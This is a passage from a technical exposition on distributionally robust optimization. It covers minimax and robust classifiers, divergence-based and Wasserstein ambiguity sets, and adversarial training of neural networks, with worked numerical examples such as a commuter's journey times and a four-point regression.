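The proof has two steps. First, moving example i by δᵢ raises its hinge loss by at most ‖w‖‖δᵢ‖, so an opponent with a total movement budget of c can raise the total loss by at most c‖w‖. Second, the opponent can achieve this increase by using the whole budget to move one misclassified example directly away from the boundary. Because that example's loss is already positive, it rises by ‖w‖ for each unit of movement.

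The second step requires at least one misclassified example, whatever the weights. The theorem therefore assumes that the classes are *non-separable*, meaning that no linear boundary classifies every training example correctly. If the classes are separable, the right-hand side is only an upper bound on the worst-case loss. This restriction matters because the popular Gaussian kernel always makes the classes separable. With a kernel, the movements also take place in an abstract feature space, where their physical meaning is less clear.

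The shared budget is just as important, because if the opponent could move each of 1,000 examples by c, the total budget would be 1,000c and the penalty could be up to 1,000 times as large. The theorem also holds for other measures of distance if the penalty uses the corresponding *dual norm*. For example, if the opponent's budget limits the largest change in any feature, the penalty is the sum of the absolute weights. An ordinary Euclidean penalty implies that disturbances are equally likely to matter in every direction. Xu and colleagues suggest measuring how the data vary before choosing a norm.

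They also give a Bayesian way to choose c. Because the penalty is proportional to c, someone with a probability distribution for the total disturbance can set c to its mean.

They make the larger claim that robustness is why support vector machines work well on new data. They treat a test sample as a disturbed copy of the training sample, divide the input space into small cells, and pair each test example with a training example that has the same label and lies in the same cell. As the samples grow, the proportion of unpaired examples shrinks to zero, which proves that the method works in the limit. But the bound is useful only when the sample is larger than the number of cells. With ten features between 0 and 1 and a maximum distance of 0.5 within a cell, there are more than 500 million cells, so the theorem can't explain why support vector machines often succeed with a few hundred examples.

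### Unknown class proportions

An opponent might change only how common each class is. A classifier's overall error rate is the average of its error rates on the two classes, weighted by their proportions. If the proportions can take any value, the worst case is that every example belongs to the class with the higher error rate. For the machine with readings around 0 or 2, the minimax cut-off is 1, where both error rates are 15.9%.

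This leads to avoidable errors if faults are usually rare. Suppose between 10% and 50% of machines are faulty. The minimax cut-off is still 1, because 50% is the least favourable fault rate. But if the fault rate were 10%, someone who knew this could choose a cut-off with an error rate of 7.0%. The minimax-regret cut-off is about 1.46, which gives error rates of 9.5% when 10% of machines are faulty and 18.3% when 50% are. Each is about 2.5 percentage points above the lowest possible error rate for that fault rate.

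Alaiz-Rodríguez, Guerrero-Curieses and Cid-Sueiro (2007), in *Minimax Regret Classifier for Imprecise Class Distributions*, trained neural networks by this criterion for problems with any number of classes and reported that the networks were robust in experiments. The advantage over minimax depends on limiting the class proportions. If the proportions can take any value and correct answers incur no loss, the two criteria choose the same classifier, because the largest regret then occurs when only one class is present. Perfect accuracy is possible in that case, so regret equals the error rate.

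### Covariate shift and maximum entropy

In *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs differs between training and use, but the probability of each label for a given input stays the same. A hospital might train a model mostly on young patients and then use it on old ones. The usual remedy is to weight each training example by P_trg(x)/P_src(x), the density of such inputs in the target population divided by their density in the training population. But a few examples with very large weights can dominate the result.

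Liu and Ziebart's *Robust Classification Under Sample Selection Bias* (2014) treats classification as a game between a classifier and an opponent. The opponent chooses the probability of each label for each input but must reproduce certain averages from the training data. The classifier's probabilities P̂(y | x) are chosen to minimize the worst-case *log loss* on the target population, where log loss is −log of the probability the classifier gave to the correct label.

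The solution to this game follows from a general result about log loss. If a forecaster knows only that the true distribution belongs to some closed, convex set, then under very general conditions the minimax forecast is the distribution in that set with the highest *entropy*. A distribution's entropy is the expected log loss when it is both the forecast and the true distribution. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, trace this result back at least to Flemming Topsøe in 1979.

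For example, suppose a shop sells at most two umbrellas a day and an average of four a week. The maximum-entropy distribution assigns probabilities of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7 to selling none, one and two in a day. Each extra umbrella halves the probability, so using this distribution as the forecast gives a log loss of 0.807 bits plus one bit per umbrella sold. The expected loss is 0.807 + 4/7 ≈ 1.379 bits for every distribution with the same average. If the maximum-entropy distribution is also the true one, any other forecast has a higher expected loss. Using it as both the forecast and the true distribution therefore gives a saddle point.

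The newsvendor experiments in which maximum entropy beat Scarf's rule therefore compared two minimax rules. Scarf's rule limits worst-case lost profit, while maximum entropy limits worst-case log loss. Grünwald and Dawid decline to recommend either maximum entropy or minimax, noting that all minimax approaches have problems.

For Liu and Ziebart's game, the maximum-entropy solution is

P̂(y | x) ∝ exp[(P_src(x)/P_trg(x)) θ·f(x, y)],

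where f contains the features whose averages the opponent must match and θ contains their weights. If the ratio is 1 everywhere, this is ordinary logistic regression. Suppose that for some input the ordinary formula would give 88% to one label. If such inputs are ten times rarer in the training data than in the target population, the same weights give only 55%, and if they never occur in the training data, the classifier gives 50%. Labels in those regions barely affect the training averages, so the opponent can choose them almost freely.

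Liu and Ziebart tested this on four public data sets, drawing 50 biased training samples from each. A classifier that always predicts 50% has a log loss of 1 bit. Their method had a significantly lower loss than this on all four data sets, whereas ordinary and reweighted logistic regression had significantly higher losses on three. On the fourth, which concerned nursery school applications, patterns in the training data carried over to the target population, and the two less cautious methods did better than the robust one. Improving on a constant 50% prediction is a modest achievement, though, and with many features the training and target populations may overlap so little that the robust classifier predicts close to 50% for most inputs.

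### Why ordinary training prevailed

These methods offered little benefit on unchanged data. With a Gaussian kernel, the minimax probability machine was within 1.5 percentage points of the support vector machine on four of the five data sets tested. The gains were larger when the test data changed in the way the designer had anticipated. The designer had to specify that change by hand, so a filter built to withstand deleted words had no guarantee against added ones.

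These classifiers also required a lot of computation. Globerson and Roweis's quadratic program needs a variable for every feature of every example, and they considered it practical for about 1,000 features and 1,000 examples. The standard collection of 60,000 digit images would need 47 million variables. With a kernel, the minimax probability machine's optimization takes time proportional to the cube of the number of training examples in the worst case, so doubling the data can take eight times as long. Neural networks can learn from a small batch of examples at a time, which let them benefit from very large data sets.

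Later papers drew on some of these ideas. *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests* (2024) adapts Huber's test to data that arrive one observation at a time. *Understanding Adversarial Training* (2015) cites the support vector machine result when connecting robust optimization to training neural networks on deliberately altered inputs.

The most direct descendants are *minimax risk classifiers*, which Mazuelas, Zanoni and Pérez (2020), in *Minimax Classification with 0-1 Loss and Performance Guarantees*, introduced. They minimize the worst-case error rate itself, instead of a substitute such as the hinge loss, and do not restrict the classifier to a particular family. As *Efficient Large-Scale Learning of Minimax Risk Classifiers* (2025) defines it, the ambiguity set is

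{p : |E_p[Φ(x, y)] − τ| ≤ λ}.

Here Φ contains chosen features of the input and label together, τ contains their averages in the training sample, and λ allows for sampling error. Suppose the only feature records whether the rule "flag any email containing the word *free*" gives the right answer. If the rule was right for 85% of the training emails and λ is 2 percentage points, the minimax classifier follows the rule and has an error rate guaranteed to be between 13% and 17%.

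With more features, the solver finds a weight μⱼ for each one. *Minimax risk classifiers with 0-1 loss* (2022) shows that the allowance for sampling error becomes a penalty Σ λⱼ|μⱼ| on these weights, as in the lasso. The features can also come from a neural network, and *Minimax Generalized Cross-Entropy* (2026), which builds on the same framework, gives the second-to-last layer as an example.

The guarantee holds only if the true distribution is in the set. Since λ accounts only for sampling error, the 17% limit no longer applies once spammers stop writing "free".

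## Ambiguity sets defined by divergences

Unlike a moment set, which keeps only a few averages of the data, a *divergence ball* keeps the whole sample. The sample is the nominal distribution, and the ball contains the distributions obtained by changing the sample's probabilities by a limited amount.

### Reweighting the sample

Let p̂ᵢ be the nominal probability of outcome i, which is 1/n for each point in a sample of n, and let pᵢ be its probability under another distribution P. The *φ-divergence* of P from the nominal distribution P̂ is

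D(P, P̂) = Σ p̂ᵢ φ(pᵢ/p̂ᵢ),

where φ is a convex function with φ(1) = 0. The ratio pᵢ/p̂ᵢ is the factor by which P changes the weight of outcome i. A ball of radius ρ contains every P with a divergence of at most ρ. The choice of φ determines which changes are expensive.

| Divergence | φ(t) | Can a data point lose all its weight? | Can an unseen outcome enter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kullback–Leibler | t log t − t + 1 | Yes | No |
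| Burg entropy | t − log t − 1 | No | Yes |
| Chi-square | ½(t − 1)² | Yes | No |
| Hellinger | (√t − 1)² | Yes | Yes |
| Total variation | absolute value of t − 1 | Yes | Yes |

The last column depends on how fast φ grows. An outcome absent from the sample has a nominal probability of zero, so any positive probability is an infinite increase. By convention, giving it probability p adds p times the limit of φ(t)/t as t grows to the divergence. For Kullback–Leibler and chi-square this limit is infinite, so no distribution in the ball includes the outcome. For the other three it is 1, so the ball can include new outcomes if the user lists them as possible. Around a training sample, users normally rule them out, which gives what Kuhn and colleagues call a restricted set. The opponent can then only reweight data points already in the sample.

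### Five losses in a chi-square ball

Suppose a decision has losses of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6 on five data points. The mean μ and standard deviation σ are both 2. Let w be the ratio of a data point's new weight to its original weight, and let E be the ordinary average over the sample. The opponent chooses the new weights to raise the mean loss, subject to ½E[(w − 1)²] ≤ ρ.

Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, solve this in two steps. Because the ratios average 1, reweighting raises the mean by E[(w − 1)(ℓ − μ)]. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most the root mean square of w − 1 times that of ℓ − μ, so

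worst-case mean ≤ μ + √(2ρ) σ.

The two sides are equal if w − 1 is proportional to ℓ − μ, which means w = 1 + √(2ρ)(ℓ − μ)/σ. For ρ = 0.02, w is 0.9 for each loss of 1 and 1.4 for the loss of 6. The weight on each loss of 1 falls from 0.20 to 0.18, the weight on the loss of 6 rises from 0.20 to 0.28, and the mean rises from 2.0 to 2.4.

This can change the decision. An alternative that always loses 2.2 has a higher mean loss, but reweighting cannot increase that loss, so the robust planner prefers it at any radius above 0.005.

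The formula is exact until it would require a negative weight. For these losses, that limit is a radius of 2, where the loss of 6 has all the weight and the worst-case mean is 6. At larger radii the formula keeps rising, but the worst-case mean stays at 6. Duchi and Namkoong prove that if the losses span a range M, the formula exceeds the worst-case mean by at most 2Mρ.

### The Kullback–Leibler dual

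For the Kullback–Leibler ball the limit is E[w log w] ≤ ρ. Hu and Hong, in *Kullback-Leibler Divergence Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization*, reduce the search over distributions to a search over a single number λ. The quickest proof uses Jensen's inequality, by which the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. For any λ > 0 and any P in the ball,

log E[e^(ℓ/λ)] ≥ log E_P[e^(ℓ/λ)/w] ≥ E_P[ℓ/λ − log w] = E_P[ℓ]/λ − D(P, P̂).

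Since the divergence is at most ρ, rearranging gives

E_P[ℓ] ≤ λρ + λ log E[e^(ℓ/λ)].

Jensen's inequality is exact when the quantity inside the logarithm is constant, which here means that w is proportional to e^(ℓ/λ). If some λ gives these weights a divergence of exactly ρ, they reach the bound. Hence

max over P of E_P[ℓ] = min over λ > 0 of λρ + λ log E[e^(ℓ/λ)].

For the five losses and ρ = 0.02, the best λ is about 10.9. Each extra unit of loss then multiplies a data point's weight by about 1.1. The loss of 6 gets a weight of 0.284, and the worst-case mean is 2.418, slightly above the chi-square result.

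A larger radius means a smaller λ and steeper weights. If a share κ of the data has the largest loss, the opponent can put all the weight there once ρ reaches log(1/κ), which is 1.61 in this example. The minimum over λ is then approached in the limit as λ falls to zero.

The planner can search for the decision and λ together, and the joint problem is convex if the loss is convex in the decision.

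### Mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation

The two balls gave nearly the same answer because all smooth divergences look alike near t = 1. For a small radius,

worst-case mean ≈ μ + √(2ρ/φ″(1)) σ,

where φ″(1) is the curvature of φ at 1, which is 1 for both balls.

Lam (2013), in *Robust Sensitivity Analysis for Stochastic Systems*, derived this for the Kullback–Leibler ball around a known distribution. He was studying how much a simulated quantity, such as the waiting time in a queue, could change if the assumed distribution of arrivals and service times were slightly wrong. The next term in his expansion is ρ/(3σ²) times the average of (ℓ − μ)³, which measures skewness. For the five losses, this term adds 0.02 and brings the estimate to 2.42, compared with the exact value of 2.418. The result requires that the loss is not constant and that its large values are rare enough for E[e^(θℓ)]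 to be finite for small θ.

The conditions are weaker when the nominal distribution is a sample. Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong (2016), in *Statistics of Robust Optimization*, let the radius shrink in proportion to 1/n and need only a finite variance and a φ that is smooth near 1. If the losses also change smoothly enough with the decision, and the decisions lie in a bounded region, the approximation holds for all decisions at once, so it describes both the loss of any one decision and the planner's optimization problem.

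Total variation fails the smoothness condition because its φ has a kink at 1. The opponent moves weight from the lowest loss to the highest, so the expected loss increases in proportion to the radius and the range of the losses, rather than their standard deviation.

A related version replaces the limit on the divergence with a penalty, so the opponent maximizes E_P[ℓ] − D(P, P̂)/δ. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2017), in *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models*, start from an expansion of this problem in which the standard deviation becomes the variance:

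worst-case value ≈ μ + δσ²/(2φ″(1)).

The two versions match when δ is about √(2φ″(1)ρ)/σ, a relation that also appears in *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025). For the five losses this gives δ = 0.1, close to the exact 1/λ of 0.092.

Even someone who only wants a low average should care about the spread, because the error in a sample mean is roughly σ/√n, and a decision with a low mean and a large spread is more likely to have looked good by luck. But Gotoh and colleagues found that robustness reduces the variance of results on new data much more than it changes their mean. They fitted a logistic regression to 569 breast cancer records and estimated its performance by resampling. With δ = 0.2, the average log-likelihood improved by 1.1% and its variance fell by 33%. In a portfolio problem with 50 months of returns on ten assets, every degree of robustness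 lowered expected utility, but at δ = 3 it fell by only 0.07%, while the variance fell by 42%. They prove that this pattern is general for small δ, which gives little reason to expect that a divergence ball will reliably improve average performance.

### Why a variance penalty is different

Minimizing μ + cσ directly, without the opponent, would apply roughly the same penalty on spread, but one problem is that the minimum is hard to compute. Duchi and Namkoong give an example in which a guess θ has loss |θ − X|, where X is −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability. The standard deviation of the loss has several local minima as θ varies. Once θ passes 2, it stays at 1.41, because moving θ further adds the same amount to every loss. The penalty is therefore not convex, and a search that follows the slope can stop in the wrong place. The worst-case mean is convex because it is a maximum of averages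 that are each convex in θ.

The penalty can also lead to choosing a plainly worse option. Suppose decision A has losses of 1, 6, 6, 6 and 6, and decision B always loses 6. A is never worse than B, but with c = 1 it scores 5 + 2 = 7 and B scores 6, because A's single loss of 1 gives it a standard deviation of 2. The matching chi-square ball has a radius of 0.5. Within it, the opponent can take all the weight off A's loss of 1, but can't push the mean above 6. In general, lowering a loss can never raise the worst-case mean, because it doesn't raise the average under any reweighting.

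### Protecting every large enough group

*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) at level α is the average loss over the worst fraction α of cases. It is a limiting case of a divergence ball, in which φ is zero from 0 to 1/α and infinite beyond, so the opponent can change the weights as long as none grows by more than a factor of 1/α.

No group that makes up a share of at least α of the data can have an average loss above the CVaR. The opponent can give everyone outside the group a weight of zero, because this multiplies the members' weights by at most 1/α. The bound holds even if nobody has thought of the group or recorded who belongs to it.

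The other balls give the same protection if they are large enough. A group with share α has a chi-square divergence of (1/α − 1)/2 from the full sample and a Kullback–Leibler divergence of log(1/α). The table applies this to the five losses. (Half of the five means the worst two and a half.)

| Smallest protected group | CVaR | Chi-square radius needed | Worst-case mean in that ball |
|---|---|---|---|
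| 100% | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 |
| 80% | 2.25 | 0.125 | 3.00 |
| 50% | 3.00 | 0.5 | 4.00 |
| 40% | 3.50 | 0.75 | 4.45 |
| 20% | 6.00 | 2 | 6.00 |

CVaR is the least conservative of these ways to protect all groups of a given size, since the chi-square ball also contains reweightings that concentrate more heavily on a few points. But CVaR still protects any collection of hard cases, even if they have nothing in common except a high loss. It may therefore be much more conservative than necessary for someone worried about particular groups.

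The same reasoning explains a link that Hu and Hong found between divergence balls and chance constraints. Suppose a quantity H must average at most zero under every distribution in a Kullback–Leibler ball of radius log(1/β). If H were positive with probability β or more, conditioning on those cases would give a distribution in the ball under which H has a positive average. So H must be positive with probability below β. For a 5% limit, the radius is about 3. Hu and Hong show that this robust constraint is identical to the Bernstein approximation, which Arkadi Nemirovski and Alexander Shapiro proposed in 2006 as a safe substitute for a chance constraint.

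### Which problems can be solved

Ben-Tal, den Hertog and colleagues (2011), in *Robust Solutions of Optimization Problems Affected by Uncertain Probabilities*, which appeared in a journal in 2013, gave a general method for problems with a finite list of scenarios. They use the *conjugate* of φ, defined as φ*(s) = max over t ≥ 0 of st − φ(t). For any of these divergences, the worst-case mean is

min over λ ≥ 0 and η of η + λρ + λE[φ*((ℓ − η)/λ)].

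The ball adds only two unknowns, regardless of the number of scenarios. For the Kullback–Leibler divergence, φ*(s) = e^s − 1, and minimizing over η gives the earlier formula. For CVaR, the expression reduces to η + E[(ℓ − η)⁺]/α, where the best η is the loss at which the worst fraction α of outcomes begins.

The robust version of a linear problem is a linear program under total variation and a second-order cone program under the chi-square or Hellinger divergence. Kullback–Leibler and Burg entropy give other convex problems, which standard interior-point methods can also solve in polynomial time. In *Phi-Divergence Constrained Ambiguous Stochastic Programs*, Love and Bayraksan adapt the approach to two-stage problems, where the planner can make further decisions after seeing the data.

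When the sample is very large, training algorithms estimate each step from a small random batch, and these estimates can be noisy. *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020) proves that their variance falls in inverse proportion to the batch size for CVaR and for a chi-square penalty. For a chi-square ball, however, the estimates stay noisy on some problems even when the batch is large.

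Ben-Tal and colleagues tested their method on a newsvendor problem with twelve products, each with a demand of 4, 8 or 10 units. They set the radius from a chi-square quantile, for sample sizes from 10 to 1,000. They then drew 10,000 sets of "true" probabilities near the estimated ones and compared the robust orders with orders computed as if the estimates were exact.

The outcome depended on the newsvendor's goal. When the goal was total profit, the robust orders earned less on average for small samples and about the same for large ones. When the goal was the profit on the least profitable product, the robust orders earned more on average, their profit varied much less, and they avoided substantial losses. The difference is probably because an error in any one of the twelve estimates can lower the minimum, whereas errors partly cancel in a total. Hellinger and Burg balls gave similar results.

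The test favoured the method, since about 95% of the "true" probabilities lay within a chi-square ball of the intended size around the estimates. Even with a correctly sized ball, robustness didn't improve total profit.

### What reweighting can't do

Reweighting doesn't change the decision if the loss has only two values. Suppose the commuter cares only about whether he is late. If his probability of being late is 5%, the worst case in a Kullback–Leibler ball of radius 0.02 is 9.9%. This worst case depends only on the original probability and rises with it, so the departure time with the lowest probability of lateness is also the robust choice. Hu and Hong prove this for any problem of minimizing a probability.

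A divergence ball makes bad data more damaging because it gives extreme readings extra weight, whereas Huber's estimator limits their influence. Suppose 99 out of 100 losses are 1 and the last is much larger because of a recording error. If each set is just large enough to protect every group that makes up 20% of the data, the error's weight rises from 1% to 5% under CVaR, 21% under chi-square and 50% under Kullback–Leibler. Kullback–Leibler is the most vulnerable because its penalty for concentrating weight grows only logarithmically.

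For the same reason, the worst-case mean over a Kullback–Leibler ball is infinite when the nominal distribution of losses has a heavy enough tail. Moving a small probability q to losses near M, which have nominal probability p, adds roughly q log(q/p) to the divergence. If p falls like a power of M, the logarithm grows much more slowly than M. The opponent can then shrink q to keep the divergence fixed as M increases, and qM still grows without limit. Hu and Hong prove that the worst-case mean is infinite at any positive radius whenever E[e^(θℓ)] is infinite for every θ > 0. Total variation and Hellinger balls have the same problem, since each contains a small Kullback–Leibler ball. The chi-square bound μ + √(2ρ) σ is finite whenever the variance is.

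The most basic limit is that an opponent who can only reweight the sample can't add new outcomes to it. The commuter's five journeys took between 20 and 35 minutes. Even with an unlimited radius, the worst case is that every journey takes 35 minutes, and the robust choice is to leave 30 minutes ahead, which guarantees an average loss of at most 10. When roadworks add 15 minutes to every journey, the average loss is 20. Two of the new journey times, 40 and 50 minutes, never occurred in the sample, so the ambiguity set would have excluded them at any radius.

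## Ambiguity sets defined by transport distance

A transport ball around the commuter's five journeys can include the longer journeys that roadworks would cause, because the opponent can move data points to values nobody has observed. The farther the points move, the more of the ball's radius they use up.

### Moving probability

Suppose three journeys took 20, 25 and 35 minutes, and we give each a probability of one third. We can turn this distribution into one with equally likely journeys of 20, 30 and 45 minutes by leaving the first alone, moving the second by 5 minutes and moving the third by 10, which is an average of 5 minutes. Moving 25 to 45 and 35 to 30 would also work, but the average would be 8.3 minutes. The *Wasserstein distance* is the lowest average among all such plans, which here is 5 minutes. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new distribution from the old one is infinite,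 because the old one gives 30 and 45 minutes zero probability.

The general definition has an *order* p of at least 1:

W_p(P, Q) = (min E[d(Z, Z′)^p])^(1/p).

Here d is the distance between two points, and the minimum is over all ways of pairing a Z that follows P with a Z′ that follows Q. The example uses order 1. Higher orders give long moves more weight, and at order ∞ the transport distance depends only on the longest move.

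Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, give an example in which the choice between a divergence and a transport distance matters. They took the histogram of grey levels in a low-contrast photograph from a poor camera and compared it with the histograms of the true photograph and of an image too dark to show much detail. The Kullback–Leibler divergence was 5.05 for the true photograph and 2.33 for the dark image, so any Kullback–Leibler ball around the low-contrast histogram that includes the true one also includes the dark one. The Wasserstein distance was 30.7 for the true photograph and 84.0 for the dark image. A divergence compares the probabilities of each grey level separately, so it does not account for level 100 looking almost the same as level 101.

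Transport distance also has a statistical advantage. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2017), in *Data-driven distributionally robust optimization using the Wasserstein metric*, point out that if the true distribution is continuous, a Wasserstein ball around a sample can contain it, but a Kullback–Leibler ball never does, however large the sample.

### A price for distance

The opponent now has infinitely many places to put each data point. Earlier methods searched for the worst distribution by non-convex optimization, with no guarantee of finding it. Duality reduces the problem to a search for one number λ, the price of moving:

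max over P of E_P[ℓ(Z)] = min over λ ≥ 0 of λρ^p + E[max over z′ of ℓ(z′) − λd(z′, Z)^p].

The average on the right is over the sample. The opponent moves each sample point to wherever the loss minus λ times the transport cost is largest, and the best λ is the value at which these moves use exactly the whole budget.

The right-hand side is an upper bound. Any plan within the budget has an average moving cost of at most ρ^p, so the average loss is at most λρ^p plus the average of (loss minus λ times cost). This last average can't exceed the average of the maxima.

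Proving equality is harder. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn proved it for losses that are the maximum of several concave functions, and turned the problem into a finite convex program, often a linear one. Blanchet and Murthy's *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport* (2016) proved it for much more general losses, nominal distributions and transport costs. Gao and Kleywegt independently released a similar result a few days later.

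For example, suppose the commuter leaves 30 minutes ahead and counts any journey of 30 minutes or more as late. Of the five journeys (20, 20, 25, 25 and 35 minutes), one was late, or 20%. With order 1 and a radius of 1.5 minutes, the opponent does best by lengthening the 25-minute journeys to 30 minutes. Each has a probability of one fifth, so moving one by 5 minutes uses 1 minute of the radius. The remaining half-minute is enough to move half the probability of the other, which raises the worst-case chance of lateness to 50%. The formula gives the same answer at λ = 0.2, where the penalty for a 5-minute move equals the gain from making a journey late, since 0.2 × 1.5 + 0.2 = 0.5. Gao and Kleywegt show that if a worst-case distribution exists for a sample of N points, there is one that splits at most one of them in this way, and so has at most N + 1 points.

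Unlike a divergence ball, a transport ball accounts for near misses. Suppose two routes each made a commuter late on one day in five. On the other four days, the first route left 10 minutes to spare and the second left 1 minute. A divergence ball of any given radius around the sample gives both routes the same worst-case chance of lateness. With a transport radius of 0.4 minutes, the worst-case chance is 24% for the first route and 60% for the second.

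### When robustness only adds a constant

The *Lipschitz constant* L of a loss is the fastest rate at which it can change per unit of distance. For the commuter's original loss, one point per minute early and two per minute late, L is 2. With order 1, moving the data by an average of ρ can raise the average loss by at most ρL. If the loss keeps rising at rate L however far a point moves, and nothing limits where points can go, then

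worst-case mean = sample mean + ρL.

This follows from duality. If the penalty per unit of distance is below L, moving a point further always raises the loss by more than the penalty, so the right-hand side is infinite. Once the penalty reaches L, no move raises the loss by more than the penalty. The minimizing penalty is therefore L, and the right-hand side equals the sample mean plus ρL.

Every departure time has the same Lipschitz constant, so with a radius of 15 minutes this formula adds 30 points to the average loss for each, and leaving 25 minutes ahead is still best. The set contains the distribution with roadworks, which raise the average loss to 30 points, within the guaranteed maximum of 36. But it also contains distributions with a one-in-a-million chance of a 28-year journey.

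Ruling out such journeys makes the method more useful. If no journey can take more than an hour, the robust commuter at the same radius leaves 36 minutes and 40 seconds ahead. The average loss with roadworks is then 8.7, compared with 20 for the most cautious reweighting. If the radius is below about 9.7 minutes, however, the robust commuter still leaves 25 minutes ahead.

### A regression with four points

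In regression, the Lipschitz constant depends on the model, so robustness does change the answer. Suppose the model predicts βx and the four training examples (x, y) are (−2, −3), (−1, −3), (1, 1) and (2, 5). Least squares gives β = 2, with every prediction off by 1.

If the opponent can move the inputs but not the outcomes, moving an input by δ can add |β|δ to the absolute error. When the absolute error is the loss and the transport distance has order 1, the Lipschitz constant is therefore |β|, and the worst-case mean is the mean absolute error plus ρ|β|.

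Squared error needs at least order 2. With order 1, the opponent could move a fraction ρ/m of the data by a distance m, which would add roughly ρβ²m to the mean squared error, and m can be as large as the opponent likes. With order 2, the root-mean-square movement is at most ρ, and the same argument as for robust least squares gives

worst-case mean = (√(mean squared error) + ρ|β|)².

The table gives the results for a radius of 0.5.

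| Loss | Order | Ordinary slope | Robust slope | Worst-case mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute error | 1 | Any from 1.5 to 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.75 |
| Squared error | 2 | 2 | 1.79 | 3.80 |
| Squared error | ∞ | 2 | 1.64 | 3.64 |

All three robust slopes are flatter than the least-squares slope. With squared error and order 2, the slope is exactly zero once the radius exceeds 1.51.

*Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning* (Blanchet, Kang and Murthy, 2016) proves that, for models with several features, |β| becomes the dual norm of the weights, as in the support vector machine result. If the moving distance is the largest change in any feature, the penalty is ρΣ|βⱼ|, and the method is the *square-root lasso*, which statisticians already used. The formula requires that the inputs can move anywhere and the outcomes stay fixed. Regularized logistic regression has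 a similar derivation.

Perturbing a distribution instead of a data matrix lets Blanchet and colleagues derive the size of the penalty from statistical theory, though they grant that the change "may appear cosmetic". In their tests, this penalty performed about as well as one chosen by cross-validation and took less computation, because cross-validation fits the model many times with different penalties.

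Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, cover every order from 2 to ∞. They show that the opponent's problem always amounts to dividing a budget of movement among the training examples. Their bounds on prediction error require a radius that doesn't depend on the noise level, a practical advantage they share with the square-root lasso.

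For other smooth losses, the worst-case mean often has no exact formula, but *Scenario-based Regularization* (2025) notes that it has a first-order expansion when the radius is small. For transport distance of order 2, the first-order term is ρ times the root-mean-square gradient of the loss with respect to the data. A small divergence ball instead penalizes the standard deviation of the losses. In *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024) likewise pair transport with norm penalties and divergences with variance penalties.

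### A fixed price for neural networks

In a neural network, the loss can rise and fall many times as the input moves, so the inner maximum is hard to find. It is NP-hard for networks built from ReLUs, a common component whose output has a kink at zero. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, avoided the problem by giving up control of the radius. They fixed the price λ and minimized the average of

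max over z′ of ℓ(z′) − λ‖z′ − z‖².

Suppose the network is smooth enough that the gradient of the loss changes by at most L′ per unit of movement. The loss then curves upwards by at most L′, and subtracting the penalty adds a downward curvature of 2λ. If 2λ exceeds L′, the loss minus the penalty has a single peak, which gradient ascent finds quickly.

In the four-point regression with β = 2, the penalized loss has a single peak only if the penalty λ is above 4. At λ = 8, the opponent does best by moving every input by 0.5, which doubles each error from 1 to 2. The squared error is then 4, and subtracting the penalty for moving, 8 × 0.25, leaves 2. Adding back λρ² = 2 at the radius reached, ρ = 0.5, gives 4, the exact worst case for this slope.

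Training alternates between moving an example by gradient ascent (15 steps in the experiments) and adjusting the network to reduce the loss on the moved example. This takes 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, about as long as other adversarial methods take.

The same calculation provides a *certificate*, an upper limit on the worst-case loss around the true distribution. For any radius, the certificate is λρ² plus the average inner maximum over the training sample, plus an allowance for sampling error that shrinks like 1/√n. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the allowance may be too large for security-critical uses, and left it out when they plotted the certificate against test results. The plots therefore support the first two terms of the bound but don't show that the full guarantee is useful. Sinha and colleagues also suggest applying the calculation directly to test examples,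 which avoids the allowance but covers only disturbances of those examples.

Their main image experiment trained a smooth network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. All the methods they compared had at least 99% accuracy on unaltered test images. Every form of adversarial training withstood attacks better than ordinary training did, and theirs did best against small attacks. The inner problem had a single peak for 98% of the training images, so the theory nearly applied. Their method did worse than its competitors against large attacks, which correspond to a low penalty on transport. With a low penalty, the inner problem no longer has a single peak, and the method becomes a heuristic like the others.

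### Fixed and shared budgets

Standard adversarial training minimizes

E[max over ‖u‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(Z + u)],

so the opponent can move every example by up to ε. Under mild conditions this is DRO over a Wasserstein ball of order ∞. The commuter who allowed for each journey being 5 minutes shorter or longer was using such a ball, with a radius of 5. In practice, the training algorithm approximates the inner maximum with one or more steps along the gradient, and may miss the worst disturbance.

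With order 2, the examples share one budget. A radius of 0.5 lets the opponent move every example by 0.5, or move 1% of the data by 5 and leave the rest in place. The order-2 ball therefore contains the order-∞ ball of the same radius, so a guarantee for the order-2 ball also covers the opponent with a fixed budget per example.

The fixed budget better describes an attacker who tampers with images one at a time, since leaving one image alone doesn't let the attacker do more to another. A shared budget makes more sense when the population itself changes and some cases change much more than others.

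### What counts as near

All these guarantees depend on the distance d, which the modeller chooses. If a model uses age in years and income in pounds, Euclidean distance treats one extra year and one extra pound as equally large changes. Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, see this choice as a way to add expert knowledge, such as by measuring distance along the routes a navigating robot can travel. They also list a badly chosen distance among the reasons transport methods fail.

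Images are an especially hard case because Euclidean distance compares each pixel separately. In a black image with a white vertical line 20 pixels tall and one pixel wide, shifting the line sideways by one pixel changes 40 pixels by one unit each, a distance of √40 ≈ 6.3. Erasing the line changes only 20 pixels, a distance of √20 ≈ 4.5. If each image's allowed changes include the harmless shift, they must therefore also include erasing the line. Gao and Kleywegt found the same fault in the Kullback–Leibler ball.

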